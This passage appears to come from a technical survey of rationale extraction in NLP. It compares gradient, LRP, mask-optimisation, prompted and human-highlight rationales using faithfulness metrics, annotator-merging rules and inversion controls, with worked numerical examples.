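Transformers such as BERT need additional rules because attention multiplies two computed quantities, the attention weights and the token representations they combine. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the representations, while AttnLRP splits it equally between the two. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal splitting makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24,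 multiplying the first two numbers first gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Gradients and integrated gradients do not depend on this order.

They also compared the methods on BERT classifiers for SST and IMDB. They first measured how well the scores correlated with leave-one-out, the change in the logit from masking a single token. In a second test, they removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and subtracted the second result from the first. A larger difference indicates a better ranking.

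| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Integrated gradients had the smallest removal gaps, and on IMDB its ranking did worse than the same ranking reversed. The correlations alone would be weak evidence against it, because leave-one-out misses redundant evidence. On IMDB, both LRP variants had gaps about twice as large as leave-one-out. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, which may explain why leave-one-out worked less well there.

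### Baselines, function words and noise

Integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the two-token example is (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output reaches its ceiling a third of the way along the path. The first token then scores 1/6 and the second 1/3, although the function and the input are the same.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They acknowledge that it corresponds to no real token, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit. Gradient × input implicitly uses the same baseline. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) object in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that experimenters have no criterion for choosing a baseline, because in ordinary use there is no correct explanation to compare with.

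Training can supply a more natural baseline. Guide Labs trained its language model Steerling-8B to reconstruct masked text, which made the mask token a familiar sign of missing information. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a token's importance by masking it and recording the change in the logit. This avoids an unfamiliar baseline, but only for models trained this way, and masking one token at a time still misses redundant evidence.

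Gradient rankings can also put function words and punctuation near the top, as with the word "a" in Basu and Chakraborty's examples. Special tokens, such as the separator that BERT places at the end of a text, also receive scores because they have embeddings, so experimenters have to exclude them if they want a rationale made of words. A high score for a token that looks uninformative may be correct, as with the classifier trained on edited punctuation, which did rely on exclamation marks. But Basu and Chakraborty found that gradient rationales can do worse than random ones in faithfulness tests, so some of these high scores are probably errors.

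Scoring tokens separately can also break up phrases. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives film-review examples where several methods picked isolated words and missed the phrase that explained a negative prediction. If a rationale includes "good" but omits the "not" before it, a reader will misunderstand the evidence.

Gradients can also be noisy, changing abruptly between nearly identical inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that outputs 0 until its input exceeds 10 and then outputs the excess. At an input of 10.01, the output is 0.01, but gradient × input is 10.01.

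Even when the function is smooth, a gradient can misestimate the effect of removing a token, because it describes tiny changes and removing a token is a large one. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) derives the error. If Δ is the change in the embeddings, the gradient's estimate is off by ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H contains the second derivatives at some point between the original and changed inputs. The second derivatives measure how quickly the gradient changes. The upper limit on the error grows with the square of the size of Δ.

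The problem may be worse in large models. *RelP* (2025) reports that gradient estimates of the effect of replacing a model's internal activations are noisy, particularly in very large language models, and uses LRP's rules instead. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) also argues for LRP, because gradients may shrink or explode as they pass through many layers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) chose AttnLRP for analysing language-model errors because of its better faithfulness, even though AttnLRP does not strictly keep the total constant. Averaging gradients over several altered copies of the input also reduces noise, but it requires more computation and more settings to choose.

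### Gradients and prompted explanations

Older comparisons of gradients, attention and LIME conflicted and are mainly of historical interest. On Movies, DeYoung and colleagues found that the three ranked differently for agreement with humans than for faithfulness. Researchers also disagreed about whether attention weights explain predictions at all, and Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, trace part of that dispute to different definitions of an explanation. Evaluations of newer methods conflicted too. Arras and colleagues list earlier evaluations in which LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit each came out best.

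Users can also get rationales from a language model by asking it which words mattered. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared such answers with attention and gradient scores. The researchers tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of short biographies labelled by medical occupation. Each method selected as many words as the human annotators had highlighted. The researchers then masked those words and measured the flip rate, which is how often the predicted label changed.

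Before fine-tuning, the test was nearly useless on e-SNLI. The models labelled only 31% to 38% of the pairs correctly, close to chance, and often predicted the same label regardless of the text. Masking every word of the input never changed Mistral's or Llama-2's prediction, so no rationale could look faithful. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model for ten passes through the training data, using 5,000 examples for e-SNLI. The flip rates on 300 test pairs became much more informative:

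| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when prompted | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Highest attention | 43.7% | 31.3% | 29.7% |
| Highest gradient norm | 50.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| Highest gradient × input | 41.3% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Random | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Human highlights | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| All words | 68.7% | 57.3% | 81.3% |

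Gradient scores clearly beat both random words and prompted explanations. Gradient × input also had a higher flip rate than prompting in the other six combinations of model and dataset, although some of the differences were only a few texts. For Mistral and Llama-3, masking the words the model named changed fewer predictions than masking random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes named too few words, or words that were not in the text. All three models are also older, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

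Human highlights had a higher flip rate than the better gradient method in seven of the nine combinations, an equal one in one and a lower one in one. The gradient scores therefore missed words that mattered to the model, even though the scores came from the model itself.

Fine-tuning also brought gradient scores closer to the human highlights on e-SNLI. For Llama-3, the F1 score between gradient × input and the highlights rose from 44.6 to 49.2, while the score for the prompted words fell from 43.1 to 30.0. Random words scored 26.5. On MedicalBios, however, Llama-3's prompted words scored higher than gradient × input after fine-tuning (59.8 versus 46.7).

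On MedicalBios, the models already labelled 83% to 90% of the texts correctly before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning reduced the flip rates of every gradient method. For gradient × input on Mistral, the rate fell from 28.4% to 16.8%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned additional cues, so the unmasked words could still support the prediction. Here again, redundant evidence can make a rationale look less faithful.

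### Searching for the rationale directly

Gradients can also guide a search for the rationale as a whole. In mask optimisation, which Brinner and Zarrieß (2023) describe in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, each word has a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the word's embedding, 0 replaces it with the embedding of a padding token, and values in between mix the two. The method, called MaRC, adjusts the mask over hundreds of steps. The gradient at each step indicates which values to raise or lower in pursuit of four aims:

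- the kept words should give the chosen class a high probability;
- the removed words should give it a low probability;
- the rationale should be short;
- neighbouring words should have similar mask values, so that the rationale forms phrases.

This search tests many masks, so it does not rely on the slope at a single point. In the two-token example, keeping only one token would leave enough evidence in the discarded text, so the second aim would favour keeping both.

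Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with a BERT classifier. It did better than two versions of gradient × input on both sufficiency (0.028, compared with 0.136 and 0.239) and comprehensiveness (0.518, compared with 0.292 and 0.248). One version of integrated gradients did slightly better than MaRC on comprehensiveness (0.528), and Shapley sampling did best on both metrics (−0.015 and 0.728). MaRC agreed best with the human highlights, especially on whole phrases. Without the second aim, its comprehensiveness fell to 0.304.

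These scores warrant some caution because MaRC optimises almost exactly what the two metrics measure. The mixed embeddings are also unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and an optimiser can exploit a network's unpredictable behaviour on such inputs. Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise and favour smooth masks to reduce this risk. Generating a rationale takes two to three minutes per text, which is too long for many uses.

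### Court cases and legal experts

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested MaRC and several attribution methods on much longer texts. They collected 1,573 European Court of Human Rights cases in which the court found a violation and 1,573 in which it did not. They then trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict the outcome, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77.

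The comparison included ISR, a system by Chrysostomou and Aletras that tries several attribution methods and rationale lengths on each text. It keeps the rationale whose removal changes the classifier's output most. In the table below, higher is better in every column, and the last column is the classifier's F1 score when given only the rationale.

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 with rationale only |
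|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

MaRC scored best on both normalised metrics, while integrated gradients and attention did about as well as random selection, but attention's rationales preserved the correct labels best. Because the methods produced rationales of different lengths, Namazov and colleagues added a remove-and-retrain test, which removes the same share of tokens for every method. Attention did best in this test and ISR beat MaRC, reversing their order on the normalised metrics. Retraining partly measures which words are informative in the dataset, so its results can differ from those of the other tests. The researchers also removed tokens only in descending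 order of signed score, so tokens with strongly negative scores stayed in the text for longer, which may have made some methods look worse.

For the human evaluation, one legal expert highlighted the facts supporting a violation in ten cases. A second expert, who saw only these highlights and the rationales from MaRC and ISR, then judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one. ISR's rationales met neither criterion in nine cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based", or strings of dates and paragraph numbers. The first expert had selected 91 passages to MaRC's 168, and these were longer on average but contained fewer words in total.

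The exact failure rates are uncertain because one expert judged ten cases. The expert also assessed plausibility, not faithfulness. LEGAL-BERT made enough errors that it may well have used cues no lawyer would accept, but the faithfulness tests conflict, so they cannot establish whether these fragments were among those cues.

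## Human annotations as the selection signal

Researchers often use human highlights as a standard for judging other signals. When they use the highlights to select tokens, the rationale depends on who marked the text, what instructions the annotators followed and how the researchers combined the annotators' choices.

### Collecting highlights

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, had crowd workers mark 100 film-review sentences from SST-2 under seven versions of the instructions. The workers knew each sentence's correct label, and three people marked each sentence. The table shows five of these versions.

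| What the annotators had to mark | Share of words marked | Share of marked words that were function words such as "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Words whose removal would make them less confident in the label | 21% | 10% |
| Words critical for predicting the sentiment | 29% | 17% |
| Words that support the sentiment | 36% | 21% |
| Parts that support the sentiment, with examples showing minimal words | 36% | 24% |
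| Parts that support the sentiment, with examples showing whole phrases | 45% | 28% |

In a 20-word sentence, that is the difference between marking about four words and marking nine. Asking about removal also produced the highest agreement between annotators on these reviews, while showing them examples did not increase agreement.

The instructions also affected which attribution method looked most plausible. Chiang and Lee compared the same attributions from the same classifier with both sets of highlights, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Integrated gradients scored 0.47 and the gradient norm 0.42 against the highlights from the removal instructions, but 0.34 and 0.41 respectively against those from the whole-phrase examples.

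Rationale length also depends on whether annotators must mark all the evidence or only enough to justify the label. The WikiAttack annotators had to mark every personal attack in a comment. The Movies annotators could leave evidence unmarked, which roughly halved the highlighted share. In FEVER, the rationale is one continuous passage, even if another passage also supports the label.

Most rationale datasets give annotators the correct label and ask them to justify it, as Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) point out in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*. Some annotators may have to defend a label they would not have chosen. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues instead let people choose the label first and then mark their reasons for it. This method does not settle whether to keep the reasons given for a wrong label. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive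 Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reused 263 of the sentences annotated this way, each with about eight annotators, and kept only the highlights of people who had chosen the correct label.

Some highlights are careless. When Chiang and Lee accepted workers with approval ratings above 80%, about 17% of the annotations on a set of commonsense questions were blank, although the instructions warned that blank work would be rejected. With a 95% threshold, about 1.7% were blank. At every threshold, some workers marked only the first word or scattered function words, so Chiang and Lee hand-picked the annotators for their comparison of instructions.

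With only one annotator per text, it's impossible to tell how much of the rationale reflects that person's habits, so it helps to compare several annotators. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between annotators' highlights in HateXplain by dividing the number of tokens both people marked by the number either marked, and found an average of only 0.35. Mathew and colleagues found more overlap than random highlighting would produce, so the choices weren't arbitrary, but annotators still differ enough that the final rationale depends heavily on how their highlights are merged.

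### Merging several annotators' highlights

Suppose three annotators highlight tokens in "The plot is thin but I loved every minute!" and none marks anything before "I". In the table below, 1 means a token is in the rationale and 0 means it is not.

| | I | loved | every | minute | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
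| And | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Or | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The And rule keeps a token only if every annotator marked it, while the Or rule keeps it if any annotator did. The And rule can leave no tokens at all. For example, if Annotator 1 had marked only the exclamation mark, the three highlights would have no token in common. The Or rule avoids this problem but includes every annotator's mistakes and quirks. Averaging preserves the disagreement, but makes it less clear which tokens belong to the rationale.

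In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) use a majority vote that keeps a token if at least half of the annotators who highlighted the text chose it. A token needs two votes if three annotators highlighted the text but only one if two did, in which case the rule is identical to Or. HateXplain contains posts of both kinds, so the threshold is stricter for some posts than for others.

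Tsukamoto and Li tested all four rules in their HateXplain experiment. They also tested SampleOneAgg, which randomly picks And, Or or majority vote for each post on every pass through the training data. Token F1 in the table measures agreement between the model's rationales and the human ones.

| Merging rule | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
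|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 69.7% | 0.448 | 0.494 | 0.096 |
| And | 68.5% | 0.531 | 0.554 | 0.051 |
| Majority vote | 68.4% | 0.562 | 0.558 | 0.072 |
| Or | 67.6% | 0.579 | 0.573 | 0.054 |
| SampleOneAgg | 69.0% | 0.569 | 0.526 | 0.040 |

Among the four basic rules, averaging gave the highest accuracy and the lowest comprehensiveness, while the Or rule gave the lowest accuracy and the highest comprehensiveness. Each rule was run only once, so the gap in accuracy (about 40 of the 1,924 test posts) may be noise.

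The comprehensiveness scores describe the rationales that the trained models produced, not the merged human highlights. A model trained with Or may learn to mark more tokens, and removing more tokens usually lowers the probability further. Tsukamoto and Li do not report rationale lengths, so the higher score may reflect longer rationales rather than more faithful ones.

Muscato and colleagues' results suggest that the gain in comprehensiveness is unreliable. They compared Or with majority vote on HateXplain and on a set of Portuguese Instagram comments, using two ways of training with rationales and a single random seed. Comprehensiveness was higher with Or in two of the four comparisons (by 0.01 and 0.06) and lower in the other two (by 0.06 and 0.20). Accuracy was lower with Or in all four, by 2.2 points in one and by 0.7 points or less in the others.

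Kamp and colleagues nevertheless favour Or over And for HateXplain. They trained four small language models with each version of the highlights and measured the relative improvement in F1 score over the same model trained without highlights. ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, improved by 22% with Or and 14% with And. Pythia, which learned to predict the next word, improved by 7% with Or and 3% with And.

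But the baselines differed too. ModernBERT without highlights scored 0.499 in the Or comparison and 0.547 in the And comparison, although the texts and labels were the same. Multiplying the baselines by the ratios gives ModernBERT a final score of about 0.61 with Or and 0.62 with And, and Pythia about 0.62 and 0.64. For the other two models, the final scores were nearly equal. The apparent advantage of Or therefore comes from its weaker baselines, which were probably caused by random variation between training runs.

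### Testing highlights on models that never used them

Carton and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether human rationales are faithful to classifiers trained only on texts and labels. They scored the rationales in six datasets (Movies, SST, MultiRC, e-SNLI, FEVER and WikiAttack) with four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa.

RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier, but the human highlights were only moderately faithful to its predictions. Keeping only the highlighted tokens lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC. Removing those tokens lowered it by 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset.

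On five of the six datasets, the highlights had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or a random forest. A weak classifier's probability may hardly differ between the full text and an empty input, so this result doesn't show that the simpler models reason more like people. The normalised metrics correct for this problem. The highlights also had very poor comprehensiveness with the simpler models.

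Poor sufficiency did not always mean more mistakes. On MultiRC, RoBERTa labelled more examples correctly from the highlights than from the full text, whereas on SST, with almost the same sufficiency, its accuracy fell. Sufficiency measures how well a rationale reproduces the original prediction, whether or not that prediction was right, so highlights score badly when they lead a classifier to the correct answer on a passage it had mislabelled.

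Brandl and Eberle tested highlights on larger language models, which they prompted to classify texts without further training. The models were versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The texts were SST sentences and much longer news articles that annotators had marked for signs of forced labour. They masked more and more tokens and tracked the gap in probability between the correct answer and the alternative. They chose the tokens using human highlights, explanations the models gave when prompted (self-explanations), gradient × input, or layer-wise relevance propagation.

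Masking the words from self-explanations produced the steepest early drop. Self-explanations were at least as faithful as the human highlights overall, especially over the first 10% of masked tokens. Relevance propagation did better than gradient × input, but both were worse than self-explanations at finding the first few important tokens.

The comparison with the gradient-based methods is uneven, though. Words in human highlights and self-explanations are unranked, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them with a greedy search that repeatedly masked whichever words would lower the model's probability most. For the gradient-based methods, they used each method's own ranking. When they masked the self-explanations in random order, the early drop in probability was much smaller. The gradient-based methods also gave high scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker at the start of the prompt, which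 no annotator could have highlighted.

The search gave human highlights and self-explanations the same help, so comparing those two is fairer. The result differs from that of Fayyaz and colleagues, who found that masking human highlights changed more predictions than masking the words the models named. The newer models, different tasks and greedy ordering may all have contributed to the difference.

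### Why highlights and models disagree

Sometimes the highlight leaves out something the model needs. In one of Carton and colleagues' FEVER examples, the claim gives the release year of the album *No Way Out*. The annotator marked the evidence about the release date but not the album's title in the sentence before. A person who has read the whole passage knows what "it" refers to, but RoBERTa lost nearly all its confidence when given only the highlight (sufficiency 0.995).

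In other texts, the highlighted words are enough to preserve the prediction, but so is the rest of the text. One WikiAttack comment contained two insults, and the annotator marked only one. That insult alone fully preserved the prediction, but removing it lowered the probability by only 0.001 because the other insult remained.

To find out how common such redundancy is, Carton and colleagues randomly dropped a growing share of each rationale's tokens and recalculated both metrics. If the tokens repeat the same evidence, sufficiency worsens slowly because the remaining tokens still support the prediction. Comprehensiveness worsens quickly because each dropped token returns to the rest of the text and restores the prediction there. Movies, SST and WikiAttack showed this pattern. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency worsened quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, which suggests that their highlighted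 tokens work only in combination.

A model may also be unable to use good evidence. In an e-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying down" on it in the second. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. Removing those words lowered RoBERTa's probability by 0.999, so the model depended on them, but keeping only those words lowered it by 0.998. Carton and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa had not learned the rule that connects the two words. The test may also be at fault, because two isolated verbs look nothing like the sentence pairs in the model's training data.

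Models also use cues that annotators had no reason to mark. *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Wagner and Foster, 2023) studied restaurant and laptop reviews, where the task is to label the opinion about one aspect, such as food or service. Annotators had marked the words that express this opinion. Wagner and Foster compared these highlights with the top quarter of tokens ranked by LIME and by a version of gradient × input. For each selection, they masked words in the training and test data, trained new BERT classifiers and averaged the accuracy over 12 runs.

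| Selected words | Accuracy with only these words | Accuracy without these words |
|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 90.1% | 78.1% |
| LIME, top quarter | 82.6% | 69.3% |
| Gradient × input, top quarter | 79.3% | 75.1% |
| Random quarter | 72.2% | 80.8% |

The classifier scored 84.6% on full sentences and still scored 69.3% with every word masked, because it had access to the aspect, product type and sentence length. The human highlights did better than the full text, partly because the annotators had already done half the task by finding the opinion about the right aspect. A neutral sentence could also have an empty highlight, which revealed its label.

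Removing the highlights left much more useful information than removing LIME's selection. In "Great food and the prices are very reasonable", the highlight for food is "Great", but "very reasonable" also suggests a positive label. When Wagner and Foster masked the opinions about every aspect, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 72.8%. The opinions about other aspects had helped the classifier, although an annotator would have been wrong to mark them.

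Like ROAR, this test retrains the classifier, so it mainly shows which words are informative for the task. Wagner and Foster's other comparison is more informative about the classifier trained on full sentences, because it measures how well LIME and gradient scores from that classifier agree with the highlights. With a fixed share of tokens per sentence, the best F1 scores were barely above 0.61, the score for selecting every word. Choosing the best length for each sentence separately raised agreement to 0.84 for LIME and 0.81 for the gradient method, so much of the apparent disagreement was about how many words to select.

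### Sufficiency and gains from training

If highlights differ this much in how well they fit a model, it would be useful to know in advance which ones are worth training on. Sufficiency looks like a natural guide, and Kamp and colleagues tested it. They used SST, HateXplain, e-SNLI, an argument-detection dataset called AURC-8, and two grammatical datasets in which the task is to detect a type of phrase or name. With several versions of some datasets, this made 14 tasks. They trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo three times on each and measured three things:

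- **Sufficiency:** how far the probability of the correct label falls when a classifier trained without highlights receives only the highlighted words.
- **Identifiability:** how well a separate model can learn to recognise the highlighted tokens. They divided its F1 score by the score from giving every token the more common answer, marked or unmarked.
- **Gain from training:** the F1 score of a classifier with an added loss that pulls its attention towards the highlights, divided by the score of the same classifier without that loss.

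For the last two, a ratio above 1 is an improvement. These are BERT's results on the tasks that aren't grammatical:

| Task | Identifiability | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Argument detection, new topics | 1.57 | 1.14 |
| Argument detection, familiar topics | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| SST | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| e-SNLI | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| HateXplain, Or | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| HateXplain, And | 1.04 | 0.99 |

The only large gain was for arguments about new topics, where BERT's F1 score rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to its 0.81 on familiar topics. On SST, BERT learned to recognise the highlights well, but directing its attention towards them did not improve its classifications.

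Kamp and colleagues expected highlights with better (lower) sufficiency scores to be easier to recognise and to produce larger gains. For BERT, sufficiency and gain were negatively correlated, as expected (−0.49), but with only six datasets the correlation was far from significant (p = 0.33). For the other models the correlation was weak or absent, and sufficiency was unrelated to identifiability for all four models.

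In the task where BERT gained most, the classifier trained with highlights was, surprisingly, 62 percentage points more accurate on the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the tenth with the best. Kamp and colleagues take such results as a sign that sufficiency measures the effect of the surrounding words more than the quality of the highlights, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

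Much of this pattern may follow from the formula for sufficiency. Kamp and colleagues take the probability that the classifier gives the correct label on the full text and subtract the probability it gives that label on the highlights. The difference can exceed 0.5 only if the first probability does, which means that the classifier was right about the full text. With two labels, the difference can fall below −0.5 only if the classifier was wrong. Its accuracy would therefore differ between the two extremes even if the highlights were random. Sufficiency was calculated with the classifier trained without highlights, but the one trained with them probably made many of the same mistakes.

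There are still good reasons to doubt that sufficiency could predict gains. If the highlighted words already produce the right answer, the classifier may already rely on them, in which case extra training on them adds little. If it cannot yet use those words, sufficiency will be poor, but the classifier has more to learn. Training can also steer a classifier away from a shortcut that works on the test set, so its score falls even though its rationales have improved. The same highlights can also suit one model and not another. On e-SNLI, for example, BERT's sufficiency was very different from that of the other three models.

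## Random and inverted selections as controls

To check whether the annotators' choice of words matters, researchers use controls, which replace the highlighted tokens with other tokens from the same text.

The table shows three controls for the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", where an annotator has highlighted "acting" and "superb".

| Control | Tokens it contains | Example | What it tests |
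|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the whole text | As many random tokens as the rationale has | "plot", "superb" | Whether any two tokens would do as well |
| Draw from outside the rationale | As many random tokens, all unhighlighted | "is", "thin" | Whether two tokens that the annotator passed over would do as well |
| Full inversion | Every unhighlighted token | "The plot is thin but the is" | Whether the rest of the text supports the prediction without the highlights |

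A random selection represents pure chance only if it is drawn from the whole text, including the highlighted tokens. Basu and Chakraborty draw selections this way in their ICE test. In SST, where highlights cover 35% of the average text, about a third of the randomly selected tokens would also be in the human rationale, compared with about a ninth in Movies.

This overlap shrinks the gap between the rationale and the control. If each token contributes a fixed amount to the score and annotators highlighted a share p of the text, the rationale's margin over random draws from the whole text is (1 − p) times its margin over draws from outside the rationale, or 65% of it in SST and 89% in Movies. Margins are therefore not comparable between studies that used different kinds of draw.

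When annotators highlight more than half of a text, too few tokens remain outside the rationale to form a control of the same size. Herrewijnen and colleagues then use all the unhighlighted tokens, so the control is smaller than the rationale.

Both kinds of random draw are weak baselines. Random selections contain many words such as "the" and "is", which annotators mostly avoid, so a crude rule such as "pick the adjectives" might also beat chance. To test whether annotators contribute more than such a rule, an experimenter could draw random tokens with the same mix of word types as the annotators' highlights.

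### Why inversion adds nothing for a fixed classifier

Write r for the human rationale and r̄ for its inverse. Keeping only r̄ produces exactly the same input as removing r, and removing r̄ produces the same input as keeping only r. It follows that:

sufficiency(r̄) = f(x) − f(r̄) = f(x) − f(x without r) = comprehensiveness(r)

comprehensiveness(r̄) = f(x) − f(x without r̄) = f(x) − f(r) = sufficiency(r)

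The sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the human rationale r determine both scores for the inverted rationale r̄. Normalising doesn't change this, since the normalised sufficiency of r̄ is one minus the normalised comprehensiveness of r. Comparing with random selections doesn't change it either, because the inverse of a random selection of k tokens from a text of n tokens is a random selection of n − k tokens.

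The identity holds only if both sides use the same classifier, predicted class and removal operator. With text replacement, both sides must also use the same replacement words. If the experimenter samples new words for each measurement, the scores match only on average.

Reversing an attribution ranking differs from inverting a selection. The top 20% of tokens in a reversed ranking are the bottom 20% in the original, which is the inverse of the original's top 80%. Scoring them gives new information unless the experimenter has also tested the top 80%. Size-matched draws from outside the rationale can also be informative because they contain only part of the inverse. Full inversion adds information only when a model is trained on the inverted selection.

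### Four signals on one sentence

A very simple classifier illustrates how the signals differ. It gives "superb" a weight of 3, "acting" 0.5, "thin" −1 and every other token 0. It adds the weights of the tokens in its input and converts the sum s into a probability of "positive" with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s). For the full sentence, the sum is 2.5 and the probability is 0.924. For an empty input, the probability is 0.5.

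The gradient of the sum with respect to each token's presence is the token's weight, so "superb" and "thin" have the two largest absolute gradients. For the random selections, the table gives the average over all 36 possible pairs of tokens from the whole sentence and over all 21 pairs from outside the human rationale.

| Selection | Probability with only these tokens | Probability without them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
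|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: "acting", "superb" | 0.971 | 0.269 | −0.047 | 0.655 |
| Inverted: the other seven tokens | 0.269 | 0.971 | 0.655 | −0.047 |
| Absolute gradient: "superb", "thin" | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.043 | 0.302 |
| Random pair from the whole text | 0.578 | 0.808 | 0.347 | 0.116 |
| Random pair from outside the human rationale | 0.434 | 0.937 | 0.490 | −0.013 |

The human rationale has negative sufficiency because it omits "thin", the only evidence against the prediction, so the classifier becomes more confident. Without the human rationale, "thin" is the only word left with any weight, and the prediction becomes "negative". The inverted selection has the same two scores in the opposite columns.

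The gradient pair includes "thin" instead of "acting", which lowers the sum for the selected words from 3.5 to 2 and raises the sum for the remaining words from −1 to 0.5, so both metrics get worse. A ranking by signed gradients would have selected "superb" and "acting", as the annotator did. The human rationale scores better here because the experimenter ignored the signs when ranking the gradients, not because the annotator had information that was absent from the gradients.

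Only 8 of the 36 random pairs contain "superb", so the average pair preserves little of the prediction. Pairs from outside the human rationale never contain "superb" or "acting", and six of the 21 contain "thin". On average, these 21 pairs do worse than an empty input, whose sufficiency is 0.424. Removing them leaves all the positive evidence in place and sometimes takes out "thin", so their comprehensiveness is slightly negative.

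The inverted selection has seven tokens, so it should be compared with random sets of seven tokens rather than with the random pairs. By the identity above, those sets have an average sufficiency of 0.116. The inverted selection scores 0.655, which is much worse, so its poor result on this example sentence is not due to its length.

### An inverted-mask test on DNA

Length is harder to rule out in *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026), which used inversion to test masks for genetic sequences. The classifier assigns a stretch of DNA to one of four superkingdoms (archaea, bacteria, eukaryotes or viruses), and to a phylum and a genus. Each sequence has 250 tokens of six DNA letters.

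They kept this classifier fixed and trained a second network, the Explainer, to give every token a mask value between 0 and 1. The token's embedding is multiplied by this value, so a value of 0.25 weakens the token without removing it. Each value in the inverted mask is one minus the original value. In a further test, they rounded the values to 0 or 1, so that each token was either fully present or absent.

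The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the individual classes, on 103,638 test sequences. Guessing would score 25% for superkingdom.

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom (4 classes) | Phylum (55) | Genus (1,878) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Masked | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Inverted mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Rounded mask | 76.42% | 52.60% | 40.86% |
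| Inverted rounded mask | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |

Some of the drop from 98.39% to 46.70% may have occurred because the classifier received less input with the inverted mask. The average mask value was 0.73, so the average inverted value was 0.27. After rounding, the mask kept about 168 of the 250 tokens and its inverse kept about 82.

A random mask of the same size would show how much, but Berman and colleagues did not include one. They could, for example, shift each mask along its sequence by a random distance, wrapping values that pass the end back to the start. This would preserve the mask values and almost all the lengths of the kept stretches.

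The Explainer was also trained to lower the classifier's accuracy on inverted masks, since its loss rewarded masks whose inverse left the classifier as uncertain as possible. The test shows that this training worked on new sequences. But the Explainer may have succeeded partly by finding patterns of weakened embeddings that confuse the classifier, which would reveal little about how the classifier treats ordinary DNA.

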